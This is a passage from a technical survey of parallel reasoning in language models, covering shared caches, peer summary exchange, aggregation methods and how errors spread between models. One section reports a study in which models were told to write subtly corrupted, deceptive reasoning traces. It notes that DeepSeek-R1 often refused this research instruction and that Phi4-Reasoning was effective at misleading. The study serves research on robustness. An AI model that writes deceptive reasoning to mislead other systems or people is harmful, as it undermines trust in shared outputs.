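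Completion coverage counts a correct part wherever it appears, so it doesn't show that the model can assemble the parts into a correct final answer. The Llama models also weren't reasoning models. Hogwild! therefore provides most of the evidence that sharing a cache improves final answers, while both papers provide evidence that copies can divide up a task.

### Latency and total computation

Parallel threads can shorten the wait for an answer without reducing the computation needed to produce it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) analyses reasoning models with the work-depth model from parallel computing. Work is the total number of operations, and depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that have to happen one after another. If $N$ threads write $K$ tokens each, the depth is about $K$ tokens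 and the work is about $NK$ tokens.

Rodionov and colleagues mostly report depth, measured in forward passes. The next table gives their results for QwQ-32B on 675 mathematics and 236 physics problems from OlympiadBench. The Hogwild! columns are for two workers, and all scores are percentages.

| Tokens per worker | Maths: one worker | Maths: Hogwild! | Physics: one worker | Physics: Hogwild! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
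| 2,048 | 40.9 | 52.0 | 22.9 | 27.1 |
| 4,096 | 57.0 | 60.9 | 26.0 | 33.2 |
| 8,192 | 65.3 | 66.5 | 31.4 | 38.1 |
| 16,384 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 36.1 | 39.0 |

With the same token limit each, two workers score higher than one in every row, though in mathematics their lead shrinks from 11.1 points to 0.5. To compare them at equal total work, the single worker must have twice the limit. It then scores higher in every mathematics comparison. With 16,384 tokens in total, for example, one worker scores 74.8% and two score 66.5%. In physics, two workers still lead by 1.1 to 2.0 points, but that is only about three to five problems.

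Rodionov and colleagues also timed a compressed version of QwQ-32B on a single graphics processor. One worker took 417 seconds to write 8,192 tokens. Two workers took 228 seconds to write the same total, and four took 121. Combining these times with the mathematics scores in the table gives a rough idea of the trade-off between speed and accuracy, though the scores come from the uncompressed model. One worker reaches 57.0% in about 207 seconds and 65.3% in 417, while two workers reach 60.9% in 228.

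Extra workers add little time because, when a model writes for one user, the processor spends most of each step waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. Once they have arrived, it can use them for several tokens in little more time than for one. A pass with four workers took about 60 milliseconds, compared with 52 for one. Hsu and colleagues therefore consider Group Think especially suitable for personal devices, where much of this processing capacity would otherwise be idle. A busy data centre already uses that capacity for other people's requests, so extra workers would compete with them.

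The Group Think paper estimates latency from the number of tokens per thread, assuming the two are roughly proportional, rather than measuring it in seconds. Its results imply that the total amount of work depends on the task. When $N$ threads list names $N$ times as fast, they write about as many tokens in total as one thread would, but when four threads find shortest paths in half as many steps, they write twice as many. Group Think did better than independent threads in most cases for the same amount of work, but Hsu and colleagues did not show that it needs less work than a single thread.

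Systems with independent threads make a similar trade of extra tokens for speed. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) trains a model to split its reasoning into threads and join them again. In its first set of training traces, the longest path was on average 26% shorter than the total number of tokens, though the traces were slightly longer than the originals. *Parason* (2026) also measures latency by counting only the longest branch of each parallel stage. In competitive programming, *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that refining one solution step by step used tokens more efficiently than independent threads, whose practical advantage was speed.

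A shared cache avoids the repeated work in methods that exchange text at intervals, where each branch has to reprocess its updated context. *Share More, Search Less* (2026) describes this reprocessing as a drawback of its own method and suggests reusing cached computation instead. But with a shared cache, the model also has to compare every new token with the other workers' tokens. In long Hogwild! runs, this made the attention calculation about 40% slower with two workers and 100% slower with four. The effect on total time was small because attention takes up only a small part of each pass.

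### Training copies to work together

Neither paper trained its models to share a cache, and later tests suggest that sharing one without training can lower accuracy. Cesa and colleagues ran the official Hogwild! code on two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 58.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 86.3% to 70.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They caution that this does not show Hogwild! to be ineffective, because these models differ from the ones it was designed on and its long answers may not have fitted within the 4,096-token limit. Their own version of Group Think cut the smaller model's accuracy to 43.7% but left the larger one's almost unchanged at 85.0%.

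LaneRoPE, a method by Cesa and colleagues, adds a second rotation to every query and key to show which thread, or lane, a token belongs to. Group Think's fixed ranges are a special case of this method, and training can adjust the rotation from there. The researchers tried two kinds of training. The first used groups of solutions that the model had written independently, and made the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The second used 4,797 artificial conversations in which one model played several assistants, taking turns to write 128 tokens each.

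The table gives average scores on four sets of mathematics problems. Each score is the accuracy of a majority vote over four attempts, whether or not the attempts share a cache.

| Model and training | One lane | Two lanes | Four lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, right and wrong solutions | 63.0 | 63.9 | 64.1 |
| 7B, conversations | 56.3 | 57.5 | 57.9 |
| 1.5B, right and wrong solutions | 52.4 | 51.7 | 51.3 |

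Without training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.1, so most of its improvement comes from the training and appears even with a single lane. Sharing among four lanes adds 1.1 or 1.6 points, and it makes the smaller model slightly worse. But writing 8,192 tokens per sequence took about as long with four lanes (347 seconds) as with one (353 seconds).

Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations*, found a slightly larger effect without a shared cache. Their method, Bridge, adds small layers that let parallel attempts exchange their internal states for the current token. Each attempt still produces its own complete answer. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 29.4% on six mathematics competitions when each attempt ran alone, 31.3% when eight ran together and 30.9% when 16 did. A version with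 equally large extra layers but no exchange scored 28.3%, so the gain does not come from the added parameters.

In these methods, every thread has continuous access to the others. In *Octopus* (Sha, Li and Zhao, 2026), the model decides when to start a branch, when to return to an earlier point and when to read another branch's cache. Sha and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions that require many searches through a collection of documents, and rewarded only correct final answers. By the end of training, the model started a new branch on the first turn of nearly every attempt, and in most attempts it read from another branch.

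They also found that whether a branch stays on its own task can depend heavily on how it receives another branch's work. In Qwen3.5, a hybrid model, some layers use attention, while others, called recurrent layers, compress everything they process into a fixed-size summary. When the software pasted another branch's work in as text, 57.9% of the next replies continued that branch's task instead of the reading branch's own. When it made the work available only to the attention layers, the share fell to 2.7%, close to the 0.5% for branches that read nothing. The recurrent layers seem to lose the reading branch's task when they process a long stretch of another branch's work.

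On 830 test questions, Octopus scored 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for a single thread with the same kind of training. Reading other branches contributed little, since the score without it was 46.3%, a difference within the margin of error. Without new branches, the score fell to 30.2%. Octopus used 3.4 times as much computation as the single thread. When Sha and colleagues ran the single thread three times and had the model pick one of the answers, it scored 50.4% with slightly less computation than Octopus.

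Reading may still reduce computation. An untrained model with 27 billion parameters used about 21% less computation when its branches could read each other's reasoning, with no significant difference in accuracy. Branches that can look up a result presumably don't have to search for it again. Sha and colleagues expect reading to help more in software engineering, where branches edit the same code and depend on each other's changes, but they have not tested it there.

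## Parallel attempts that exchange summaries

Copies of a model that share a cache can read every token the others write. In LeaP, the method from *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models*, parallel attempts exchange only short summaries. Its main purpose is to rescue attempts that start badly.

### What a bad opening costs

The researchers first measured how much a bad opening lowers accuracy. For each of several models, including QwQ-32B, they took ten AIME 2024 problems that the model solved in some attempts and failed in others. They kept the first 15% of one failed attempt per problem and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the model started from scratch.

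The inserted text here is about the right problem and in the model's own style, so the model has less reason to abandon it than in Li and Goyal's recoverability test, where the inserted text is about another problem. Openings from successful attempts raised accuracy, but a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still failed about a quarter of the time when it started from one.

Ten openings per model is a small sample, and the decisive mistake may often come after the opening. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) describes a similar test in which Qwen3-4B continued its own failed AIME 2026 attempts from ten evenly spaced points. In the attempts shown, the success rate was high from early points, then fell sharply and stayed low. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) suggests that once a trace contains a wrong assumption, later reasoning tends to justify it, which could explain this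 drop. In one geometry problem, a model wrongly assumed that the corners of a polygon lay on a circle. It found the right answer after the software cut the trace just before that assumption and restarted the model from there.

Cutting a failed attempt back to its last valid step doesn't always help. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarted failed attempts from that step, and some reached the right answer while others kept failing. An attempt may therefore need new information as well as another try, and it may need that information at any point.

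### Pausing, summarizing and routing

In several of the LeaP tests, the attempts pause about every 4,000 tokens. The software adds a phrase such as "Wait, let me quickly recap what I've concluded so far", and the model continues from there with a summary of at most 256 tokens. The software then pastes usually two or four summaries from other attempts into each trace, labelled "Peer 1", "Peer 2" and so on.

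The routing rule can choose the summaries most similar to the attempt's own, the least similar ones, or half of each. For summaries $s_i$ and $s_j$, similarity is

$$\mathrm{similarity}(s_i, s_j) = 1 - \frac{D(s_i, s_j)}{\max(|s_i|, |s_j|)}$$

Here $D$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one summary into the other, and $|s_i|$ is the length of $s_i$ in characters.

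Suppose four attempts at the gem problem have written very short summaries, and attempt 1 has misread the question.

| Attempt | Summary | Edits from attempt 1 | Similarity to attempt 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 210 rubies | – | – |
| 2 | 140 rubies | 2 | 1 − 2/10 = 0.80 |
| 3 | 280 emeralds | 8 | 1 − 8/12 = 0.33 |
| 4 | 595 gems | 8 | 1 − 8/10 = 0.20 |

If attempt 1 receives two summaries, they come from attempts 2 and 3 under the similar rule, 3 and 4 under the dissimilar rule, and 2 and 4 under the mixed rule.

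The formula compares characters, not meaning, so Attempt 2 counts as the most similar even though it contradicts the mistake most directly. Real summaries can be a paragraph long, so differences in wording will usually outweigh a difference in one number. A "dissimilar" peer is one that phrases things differently, and it may still agree with the receiver.

### What exchange adds to a single attempt

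The researchers tested LeaP on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, 198 GPQA questions, and ten problems from AIMO, another mathematics competition. The table gives the accuracy of single attempts, averaged over these four sets, when each attempt received four summaries at a time. The first two models are distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | No exchange | Similar peers | Mixed peers | Dissimilar peers | Random peers |
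|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.39 | 47.12 | 48.68 | 49.88 | 48.87 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 53.36 | 59.14 | 59.74 | 59.44 | 59.63 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.39 | 70.96 | 71.02 | 72.00 | 71.75 |

Every form of exchange helped, by 3.6 to 6.5 points. Dissimilar peers generally helped more than similar ones, but for the 14B model the difference was only 0.3 points with four summaries, and with two, similar peers helped slightly more. Randomly chosen peers came second in every row, so the routing rule adds little. The averages give the ten AIMO problems as much weight as the 198 GPQA questions.

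How often attempts exchanged summaries mattered more than which peers' summaries they received. When the interval between exchanges grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the 7B model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 64.48% to 53.44%, close to the 51.35% it reached without any exchange. The 14B model's accuracy peaked at four summaries and was lower with larger numbers, up to 16.

Exchange also reduced the damage from bad openings, cutting the 14B model's loss from 19.88 points to 7.81. In another test, the researchers supplied the first 30% of each attempt, with 16 attempts at each of ten problems. Even when all the openings came from failed attempts, exchange raised accuracy from 28.75% to 41.88%. The 28.75% accuracy without exchange means that some attempts recover on their own, and their summaries can then help the rest.

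One of the published examples asks for the greatest number that is less than the squared diagonal $BD^2$ of every rhombus of a certain kind. An attempt with a bad opening answered 80 when it worked alone. With exchange, an attempt with the same opening received a peer's answer of 480, which is correct, and adopted it. The researchers mark this attempt's own earlier summary as incorrect, but it contained the formula

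$$BD^2 = \frac{80 + 96b^2}{1 - b^2}$$

and noted that the value is smallest as $b$ approaches 5/6. At that point the formula gives 480. The attempt had therefore done nearly all the work, and the peer supplied the final number.

Exchanging summaries can also fail. The 7B model sometimes reached its 256-token limit before it had summarized its reasoning. In one case, QwQ-32B ignored the summaries and wrote as if it were working alone. The researchers then trained smaller models on successful LeaP traces. This raised the 7B model's average on the three mathematics sets from 47.99% to 49.90%, but raised the 14B model's average only from 60.90% to 61.08%.

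### Whether exchange widens the search

A higher score for single attempts doesn't mean that the group solves more problems. For the 14B model on the three mathematics sets, exchange raised single-attempt accuracy from 53.33% to 60.90%, but majority-vote accuracy only from 66.67% to 67.78%. The entire gain in voting comes from solving one more AIME 2024 problem, out of 70 problems across the three sets. For a 1.5B model, majority voting solved one fewer problem with exchange.

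Exchanging summaries may have partly the same effect as a final vote, but earlier. Suppose 20 of 32 independent attempts at the gem problem reach the right answer, 595, so the vote is already right. If exchange raises that number to 30, single-attempt accuracy on the problem rises from 62.5% to 93.8%, but the vote stays the same. Exchange improves the vote only if it makes the right answer the most common one when it wasn't before. This may have happened on one AIME problem that the researchers examined closely, where exchange raised the number of correct attempts by QwQ-32B from 8 of 32 to 20.

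A system can also count answers early without any exchange between attempts. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) interrupts independent attempts at intervals and makes each one state its current answer. The LeaP experiments don't include a comparison with early votes of this kind, which would show whether LeaP's summaries contribute more than a count of answers would.

Results on GPQA are more favourable. With four dissimilar peers, voting accuracy rose from 50.00% to 58.59% for the 7B model, from 55.05% to 59.60% for the 14B model and from 60.61% to 63.64% for QwQ-32B. The researchers suggest that peers can supply facts as well as reasoning. The vote on GPQA also used eight attempts instead of 32, so independent voting may have left more room for improvement.

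LeaP also solved some AIME problems that the 7B and 14B models had failed in all 32 independent attempts. This is weaker evidence than it seems that LeaP widens the search, because a model with a 3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 32 about 38% of the time. Exchanging summaries may have spread a rare success that more independent attempts would also have produced.

Exchange can even make a vote less informative if it makes the attempts' mistakes more alike. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, gives a formula for the effective number of votes:

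$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent votes. If exchange raised the correlation to 0.6, they would be worth only 1.5. The LeaP researchers did not measure this correlation. Differences between attempts are also hard to create on purpose. The same paper found that giving voters different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not help.

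### Merging attempts in rounds

Some later methods let attempts finish and then have the model combine them. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model first writes 16 solutions. The model then writes 16 new ones, each after reading four randomly chosen solutions from the previous round, and repeats this for several rounds. The final answer comes from a random solution in the last round.

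A solution with a wrong answer can still contribute a useful step. In one example, the model had to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1. All four solutions it read had ruled out multiples of 5, but only one had also ruled out even numbers. The model used both facts in its merged solution, which left ten divisors to check, and found that the sum was 1 + 21 + 81 = 103.

Venkatraman and colleagues compared this method with a majority vote over the same number of generated solutions, 160. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

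| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Games | Pattern puzzles | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9 | 27.2 | 53.9 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| Majority vote | 68.3 | 35.0 | 65.2 | 46.1 | 48.2 |
| Repeated merging | 73.2 | 47.6 | 69.0 | 52.0 | 47.4 |

Merging did better than voting on every benchmark except SuperGPQA, so reading other solutions can work better than counting their answers. But the two methods weren't compared at equal computation, because each merging step has to process four earlier solutions of up to 8,192 tokens each, while each attempt in a vote processes only the problem.

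The researchers also tracked the share of problems that at least one of the 16 solutions got right. This share stayed fairly stable from round to round in mathematics and fell by 6% to 8% in programming, while the accuracy of a single solution rose towards it. Merging therefore seems to spread good solutions through the group more than it solves problems that the whole group had failed. The researchers also estimated the variety of the solutions by comparing numerical representations of the text, and found that it rose after the first merge and then steadily declined.

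The same method works with summaries when the full trace is hidden. Venkatraman and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write a summary along with each answer, and its score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 37.8% to 59.3%. They compared the method with repeatedly refining one solution, but not with voting among answers.

*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes on even less, sending only the concluding text of each attempt to the next round. This lets the model draw on far more reasoning than it could read at once. With 16 attempts followed by one that combined them, the 8-billion-parameter PaCoRe model solved 92.9% of HMMT 2025 problems, using about 869,000 tokens per problem. A vote over 16 attempts reached 85.9% with 773,000 tokens, and increasing the number of attempts to 256 didn't help (84.7% with 12.4 million tokens). However, the voting attempts came from the model before PaCoRe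 training, so the training may explain part of the gap.

That training was necessary because the untrained model often ignored the messages on programming problems and started from scratch. Hu and colleagues discarded training examples in which most of the messages were right, so that the model could not succeed by copying the majority. As training went on, the model more often reached a correct answer even when every message it received was wrong. They take this as evidence that it builds new solutions out of failed ones. But the model could also have solved some of these problems without the messages, so its success rate needs to be compared with that of fresh attempts.

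Training can also target variety directly. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, note that a model's parallel attempts are often redundant and normally written without preparation for a later merge. They reward the attempts as a group if at least one is right, and reward the merging step based on its own answer.

### When to start sharing

If early exchange makes attempts too alike, delaying it may help. *Share More, Search Less* delays exchange until the attempts produce fewer new findings. Every 2,048 tokens, the model extracts short findings from each attempt, such as an intermediate result or a counterexample, and the software adds those that aren't near-duplicates to a common pool. The software gives the attempts access to the pool only after the rate of new findings has fallen below 40% of its initial level, and stops updating them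 when the rate falls below 10%.

With 64 attempts by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this schedule gave single-attempt accuracies of 58.4% on HMMT 2024 and 66.8% on HMMT 2025. Sharing from the start lowered them to 53.1% and 63.4%. Waiting until the rate had fallen below 30% lowered them to 53.9% and 59.7%, so sharing can also start too late.

Sharing summaries can reduce repeated findings, but it can also reduce how much each attempt finds. Suppose four independent attempts find ten useful facts each, and 18 of those 40 findings are repeats. The group then has 22 different facts. If sharing cuts the repeats to four but each attempt finds only eight facts, the group has 32 − 4 = 28. If sharing makes the attempts so alike that each finds only six, still with four repeats, the group has 24 − 4 = 20, which is fewer than without sharing.

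For the same waiting time, the schedule improved majority votes as well as single attempts, so the researchers conclude that the attempts weren't merely agreeing sooner. At equal computation, however, the method compares less favourably because it requires reprocessing that a shared cache avoids.

LeaP's results also suggest that an exchange works best early, but not immediately. With only one exchange, the 14B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at 69.48% when the exchange came at about 4,000 tokens. At about 12,000 tokens, the latest point tested, accuracy was 65.33%, barely above the 64.47% without an exchange. For QwQ-32B, the share of exchanges that changed an attempt's direction peaked at 18% after about 8,000 tokens and fell to 6% by 24,000.

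Studies of conversations between models show similar risks from early agreement. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers 2,677 conversations in which a group reached its decision in a flawed way. In 571 of them, an early answer or a dominant participant set a direction that the group never changed. In the open-ended idea-generation experiments in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), initial ideas varied most when each model wrote its own before reading the others'. Splitting the models into subgroups increased variety midway through the discussion.

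## How wrong reasoning spreads from one model to another

When separate attempts at a problem exchange summaries, they can settle early on the same mistake. A model that adopts a whole trace also adopts any errors in it. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often good traces correct the receiving model's answers and how often bad ones spoil them. *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) measured both effects in the same set of models.

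### Measuring benefit and harm

The four providers were Gemma3-27B, Llama3.1-8B and two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models, Phi4-Reasoning and a version of DeepSeek-R1. The seven receivers ranged from 2 to 70 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model. Two of the benchmarks, GSM8K and the smaller SVAMP, consist of mathematical word problems. The other two, CommonsenseQA and ARC, are multiple-choice. ARC covers science and is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

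Each provider wrote one trace per question, and every receiver got the same trace. The provider then had to rewrite its trace to include one "subtle but fatal error", while keeping the length and tone and leaving out the final answer. In the gem problem, the rewritten trace might add 35 instead of subtracting it, get 210 rubies and stop at 420 emeralds. Because the provider altered its own text, a receiver could not spot the flawed version by a change in style.

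Aggarwal and colleagues defined three measures. Verifiability is how often the receiver reaches the provider's conclusion, right or wrong, across all the questions $Q$ in a benchmark:

$$\text{Verifiability} = \frac{|Q_{\text{agree}}|}{|Q|} \times 100$$

Correctability is the share of the receiver's own wrong answers that an unaltered trace repairs, and deceptiveness is the share of its own right answers that it abandons after reading a corrupted trace:

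$$\text{Correctability} = \frac{|Q_{\text{helped}}|}{|Q_{\text{wrong}}|} \times 100 \qquad \text{Deceptiveness} = \frac{|Q_{\text{harmed}}|}{|Q_{\text{correct}}|} \times 100$$

These two measures use only questions that all four providers had answered correctly. In GSM8K, 833 of the 1,319 questions qualified. The unaltered traces therefore ended in right answers, though nobody checked their steps. The table gives averages over all 28 pairs of models, in percent.

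| Benchmark | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers overturned | Provider's conclusion recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.2 | 49.2 | 96.6 |
| SVAMP | 73.4 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ARC | 64.0 | 27.9 | 81.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.0 | 29.9 | 80.5 |

The averages weight every pair equally, although on GSM8K the smallest receiver had only 40 right answers that could be overturned and Phi4-14B had 456. Corrupted traces overturned about 41% of right answers on GSM8K when each answer is weighted equally instead. The results were similar on new questions written in the style of each benchmark, so they do not depend on the models having memorized the originals.

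The benefit depended mainly on the receiver. On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers repaired ranged from 49% to 99% across receivers, but only from 67% to 73% across providers. Harm depended more on the provider. Corrupted traces from DeepSeek-R1 overturned 15% of right answers on GSM8K, and those from Phi4-Reasoning overturned 77%. Across receivers, the share overturned ranged from 27% to 63%.

DeepSeek-R1's figure is low partly because it often refused to corrupt a trace and returned a correct one. Without DeepSeek-R1, the range across providers is 32% to 77%, not much wider than the range across receivers. The comparison also depends on how well each provider follows an instruction to mislead, so Phi4-Reasoning may be good at writing deceptive traces on request without making more mistakes than other models in ordinary use.

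### When sharing stops paying

These results make it possible to estimate how many bad traces a receiver can tolerate. Let $G$ be the number of wrong answers that sound traces would repair and $L$ the number of right answers that corrupted traces would overturn. If a share $q$ of the traces is corrupted, sharing gains $(1-q)G$ answers and loses $qL$. The two are equal when

$$q = \frac{G}{G+L}$$

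On ARC, Phi4-14B got 735 of the 757 questions right on its own and 22 wrong. Sound traces corrected 69% of the wrong answers, so $G$ is about 15. Corrupted traces turned 16% of the right answers wrong, so $L$ is about 118. Sharing therefore lowers accuracy once more than about 11% of traces are corrupted.

At the other extreme, Llama3.1-70B got 304 GSM8K questions right and 529 wrong. Sound traces repaired 99% of the wrong answers, or about 524, and corrupted ones overturned 36% of the right answers, or about 109. This puts the threshold at about 83%. Corrupted traces were more than twice as likely to overturn Llama3.1-70B's right answers as Phi4-14B's, but Llama3.1-70B had far more to gain from sound traces.

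The calculation assumes that sound traces never make a right answer wrong, that corrupted traces never correct a wrong one, and that corruption is equally likely on every question. The result for Phi4-14B is very sensitive to the first assumption. If sound traces overturned just 1% of its right answers, it would lose about seven of the 15 answers it gains, and the threshold would fall to about 6%. At 2%, it would gain almost nothing, even with no corrupted traces.

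The threshold also depends on the provider. Phi4-14B's 16% is an average over four providers, so the figure for the most harmful provider could be as high as 64% if the other three did no harm. With the same repair rate, sharing would then stop being beneficial overall at about 3%.

### How the test affects the results

The prompt gave the receivers little encouragement to question the trace. It contained the trace and the question, followed by "Using the logic provided, what is the final answer?" It specified an answer format but included no instruction to reason first, so a receiver that followed a bad trace was, in a sense, following the prompt.

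The receivers' scores without a trace are also suspiciously low. On GSM8K questions that all four providers had solved, Llama3.1-70B scored only 36%, even though one of those providers was an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. Gemma3-12B scored 7% on ARC, where guessing would give 25%, so many of its answers were probably in the wrong format. Some of the "repairs" may therefore come from giving a model worked steps it could have written itself, or from showing it how to format an answer.

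This could change the second threshold substantially. Suppose Llama3.1-70B had been able to reason first and had solved 95% of the GSM8K questions alone. With the same repair and overturning rates, its threshold would drop from 83% to about 13%, close to that of Phi4-14B on ARC. The overturning rate would probably change too, so 13% is only a rough estimate of how far the threshold would fall without the low starting score.

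The recovery and repair results are hard to reconcile. In the recovery test, Falcon3-10B reached the provider's conclusion on 97% of GSM8K questions, which leaves about 40 disagreements. But in the repair test, it got about 350 questions wrong after reading traces from providers that had answered them correctly. The two tests must have differed in the text or instructions given to the receiver, or in the scoring. Perhaps only the traces in the recovery test included the provider's final answer, in which case the high recovery rates may mostly reflect copying.

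A stated answer can outweigh the reasoning before it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct steps followed by a wrong final answer. Models from several families with about 7 billion parameters got almost every problem wrong. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so 1% of the time. The corrupted traces in the test by Aggarwal and colleagues were supposed to contain no final answer, but a trace that goes wrong naturally usually includes one. The test may therefore understate the harm to small models that read such traces.

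Some corrupted traces were also unreadable or unrelated to the question. Two people and a language model checked 1,000 of them. All three agreed on 925, and they judged 24.5% of those incoherent. A receiver that gives a wrong answer after reading an incoherent trace has not adopted bad reasoning from it. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report how often the coherent traces alone changed right answers to wrong ones.

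### When the receiver can keep reasoning

When models can write further steps, they resist errors much better in easy problems than in hard ones. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted one error in correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, cut each solution just after the error and had the model continue. On GSM8K, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. The share rose to 22.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and to 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. Numerical errors alone caused wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on difficult multistep arithmetic, so the type of error was not the main reason for the rise.

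In this test, errors spread most when the model was least able to solve the problem itself. That could also explain why corrupted traces did more damage on GSM8K than on ARC in the test by Aggarwal and colleagues. Most receivers could answer the science questions from memory, but few could do several steps of arithmetic without writing them down.

Aravindan and Kejriwal found that some models check the reasoning they are given, while others carry its errors forward. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons and a friend gives him three times as many. The supplied solution added 42 and 14 and got 54 instead of 56. The next step was to halve the total, so GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong figure a typo and recalculated it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy from errors of this kind, while GPT-5.2 fell from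 99% to 92% and Ministral 3B from 80% to 22%.

Larger models generally did better in that test, but they were not consistently harder to mislead in the one by Aggarwal and colleagues, where Llama3.1-70B was easier to mislead than Phi4-14B on all four benchmarks. Larger models may do better because they can rework a calculation, which helps little if they answer immediately. The problems are also grade-school level, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that even a strong model could follow a planted error on a problem near the limit of its ability.

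### Mistakes that nobody planted

Provider models also make mistakes without being told to, and those mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than deliberate ones. In *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), one model solved 500 arithmetic problems after reading another's ordinary worked solutions. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama 3.2's solutions, it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

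Reitich gives a general condition for a gain. If the receiver's accuracy alone is $p$, and reading the solutions repairs a share $c$ of its wrong answers and overturns a share $\gamma$ of its right ones, sharing helps when

$$c > \frac{p}{1-p}\,\gamma$$

At 75% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than three times the overturning rate for a model to gain, and at 95% it has to be more than 19 times. Llama 3.2 lost 114 right answers and had only 81 wrong ones to repair, so at that overturning rate it could not have gained from Mistral even if it had repaired every mistake. A developer could check this condition before connecting two models by testing them on problems with known answers, without knowing which traces were bad.

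Copies of one model can mislead each other too. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of a small model exchanged shortened explanations over three rounds. In the worst configuration, reading the other copies' reasoning turned 70% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. Copies that reviewed only their own answers did as well or better with less than half the tokens. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) found that accuracy can fall during a debate even when strong models outnumber weak ones.

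A receiver may adopt another model's answer before it writes any reasoning of its own. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied cases in which a model changed its answer during a debate with copies of itself. They made the model answer immediately after it read the other copies' messages. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of these immediate answers matched the one it later argued for, compared with 22.3% when it had reconsidered alone. In such cases, the reasoning mostly defends a choice the model has already made, so giving a receiver room to reason is only a partial safeguard.

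### More agreement without more accuracy

If a wrong trace misleads several receivers in the same way, they will agree with each other. Pal and colleagues measured agreement, the share of model pairs that give the same answer, among five reasoning models on 100 medical calculations from MedCalc-Bench. It rose from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66% when the models read the same trace, even though the researchers had removed explicit statements of the answer. A single model run twice, once with and once without randomness in its choice of tokens, gave the same answer only about 20% to 50% of the time.

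Accuracy changed much less. The models averaged 32% with their own reasoning and between 23% and 40% with shared traces, depending on the traces' source. Two models can't both be right more often than their average accuracy, so when agreement is 66%, both are right in at most 40% of comparisons. They therefore give the same wrong answer in at least 26% of comparisons, or about two in five of the cases where they agree.

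To make traces less specific to one model, Pal and colleagues also combined text from several models. At each step, two generator models each propose three continuations of at most 15 tokens. A third model, the evaluator, computes how surprising each candidate is, and the software adds the least surprising one to the trace. The generators then continue from the extended trace until one of them ends the reasoning or the trace reaches a length limit.

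The measure of surprise is perplexity. For a candidate of $m$ tokens, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(x_i \mid \text{the text so far})\right)$$

If the evaluator gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2; at one quarter, it is 4. A low perplexity means the wording is predictable to the evaluator, but the statement may still be false. In the gem problem, the incorrect "so there are 210 rubies" could have a lower perplexity than a correct but oddly phrased sentence.

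Combined traces usually produced more agreement between models than traces from one model, especially when GPT-OSS-20B was the evaluator. But the best combination averaged 40% accuracy, compared with 39% for traces that GPT-OSS-20B wrote alone. In a survey that covered only four kinds of trace, 15 researchers tended to prefer the kinds that produced more agreement, and their ratings followed agreement more closely than accuracy.

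The reinforcement learning results show even more clearly that agreement can rise without accuracy improving. Training Llama-3.2-3B on medical calculations improved the accuracy of models that read its traces, but training the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on them did not. Agreement rose in both cases, from 25% to 46% with Llama's traces and from 11% to 39% with DeepSeek's.

### What agreement is worth as evidence

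Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems, even if neither has read the other's reasoning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared many models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on the other, roughly double the rate expected by chance, or more. More accurate models made more similar errors.

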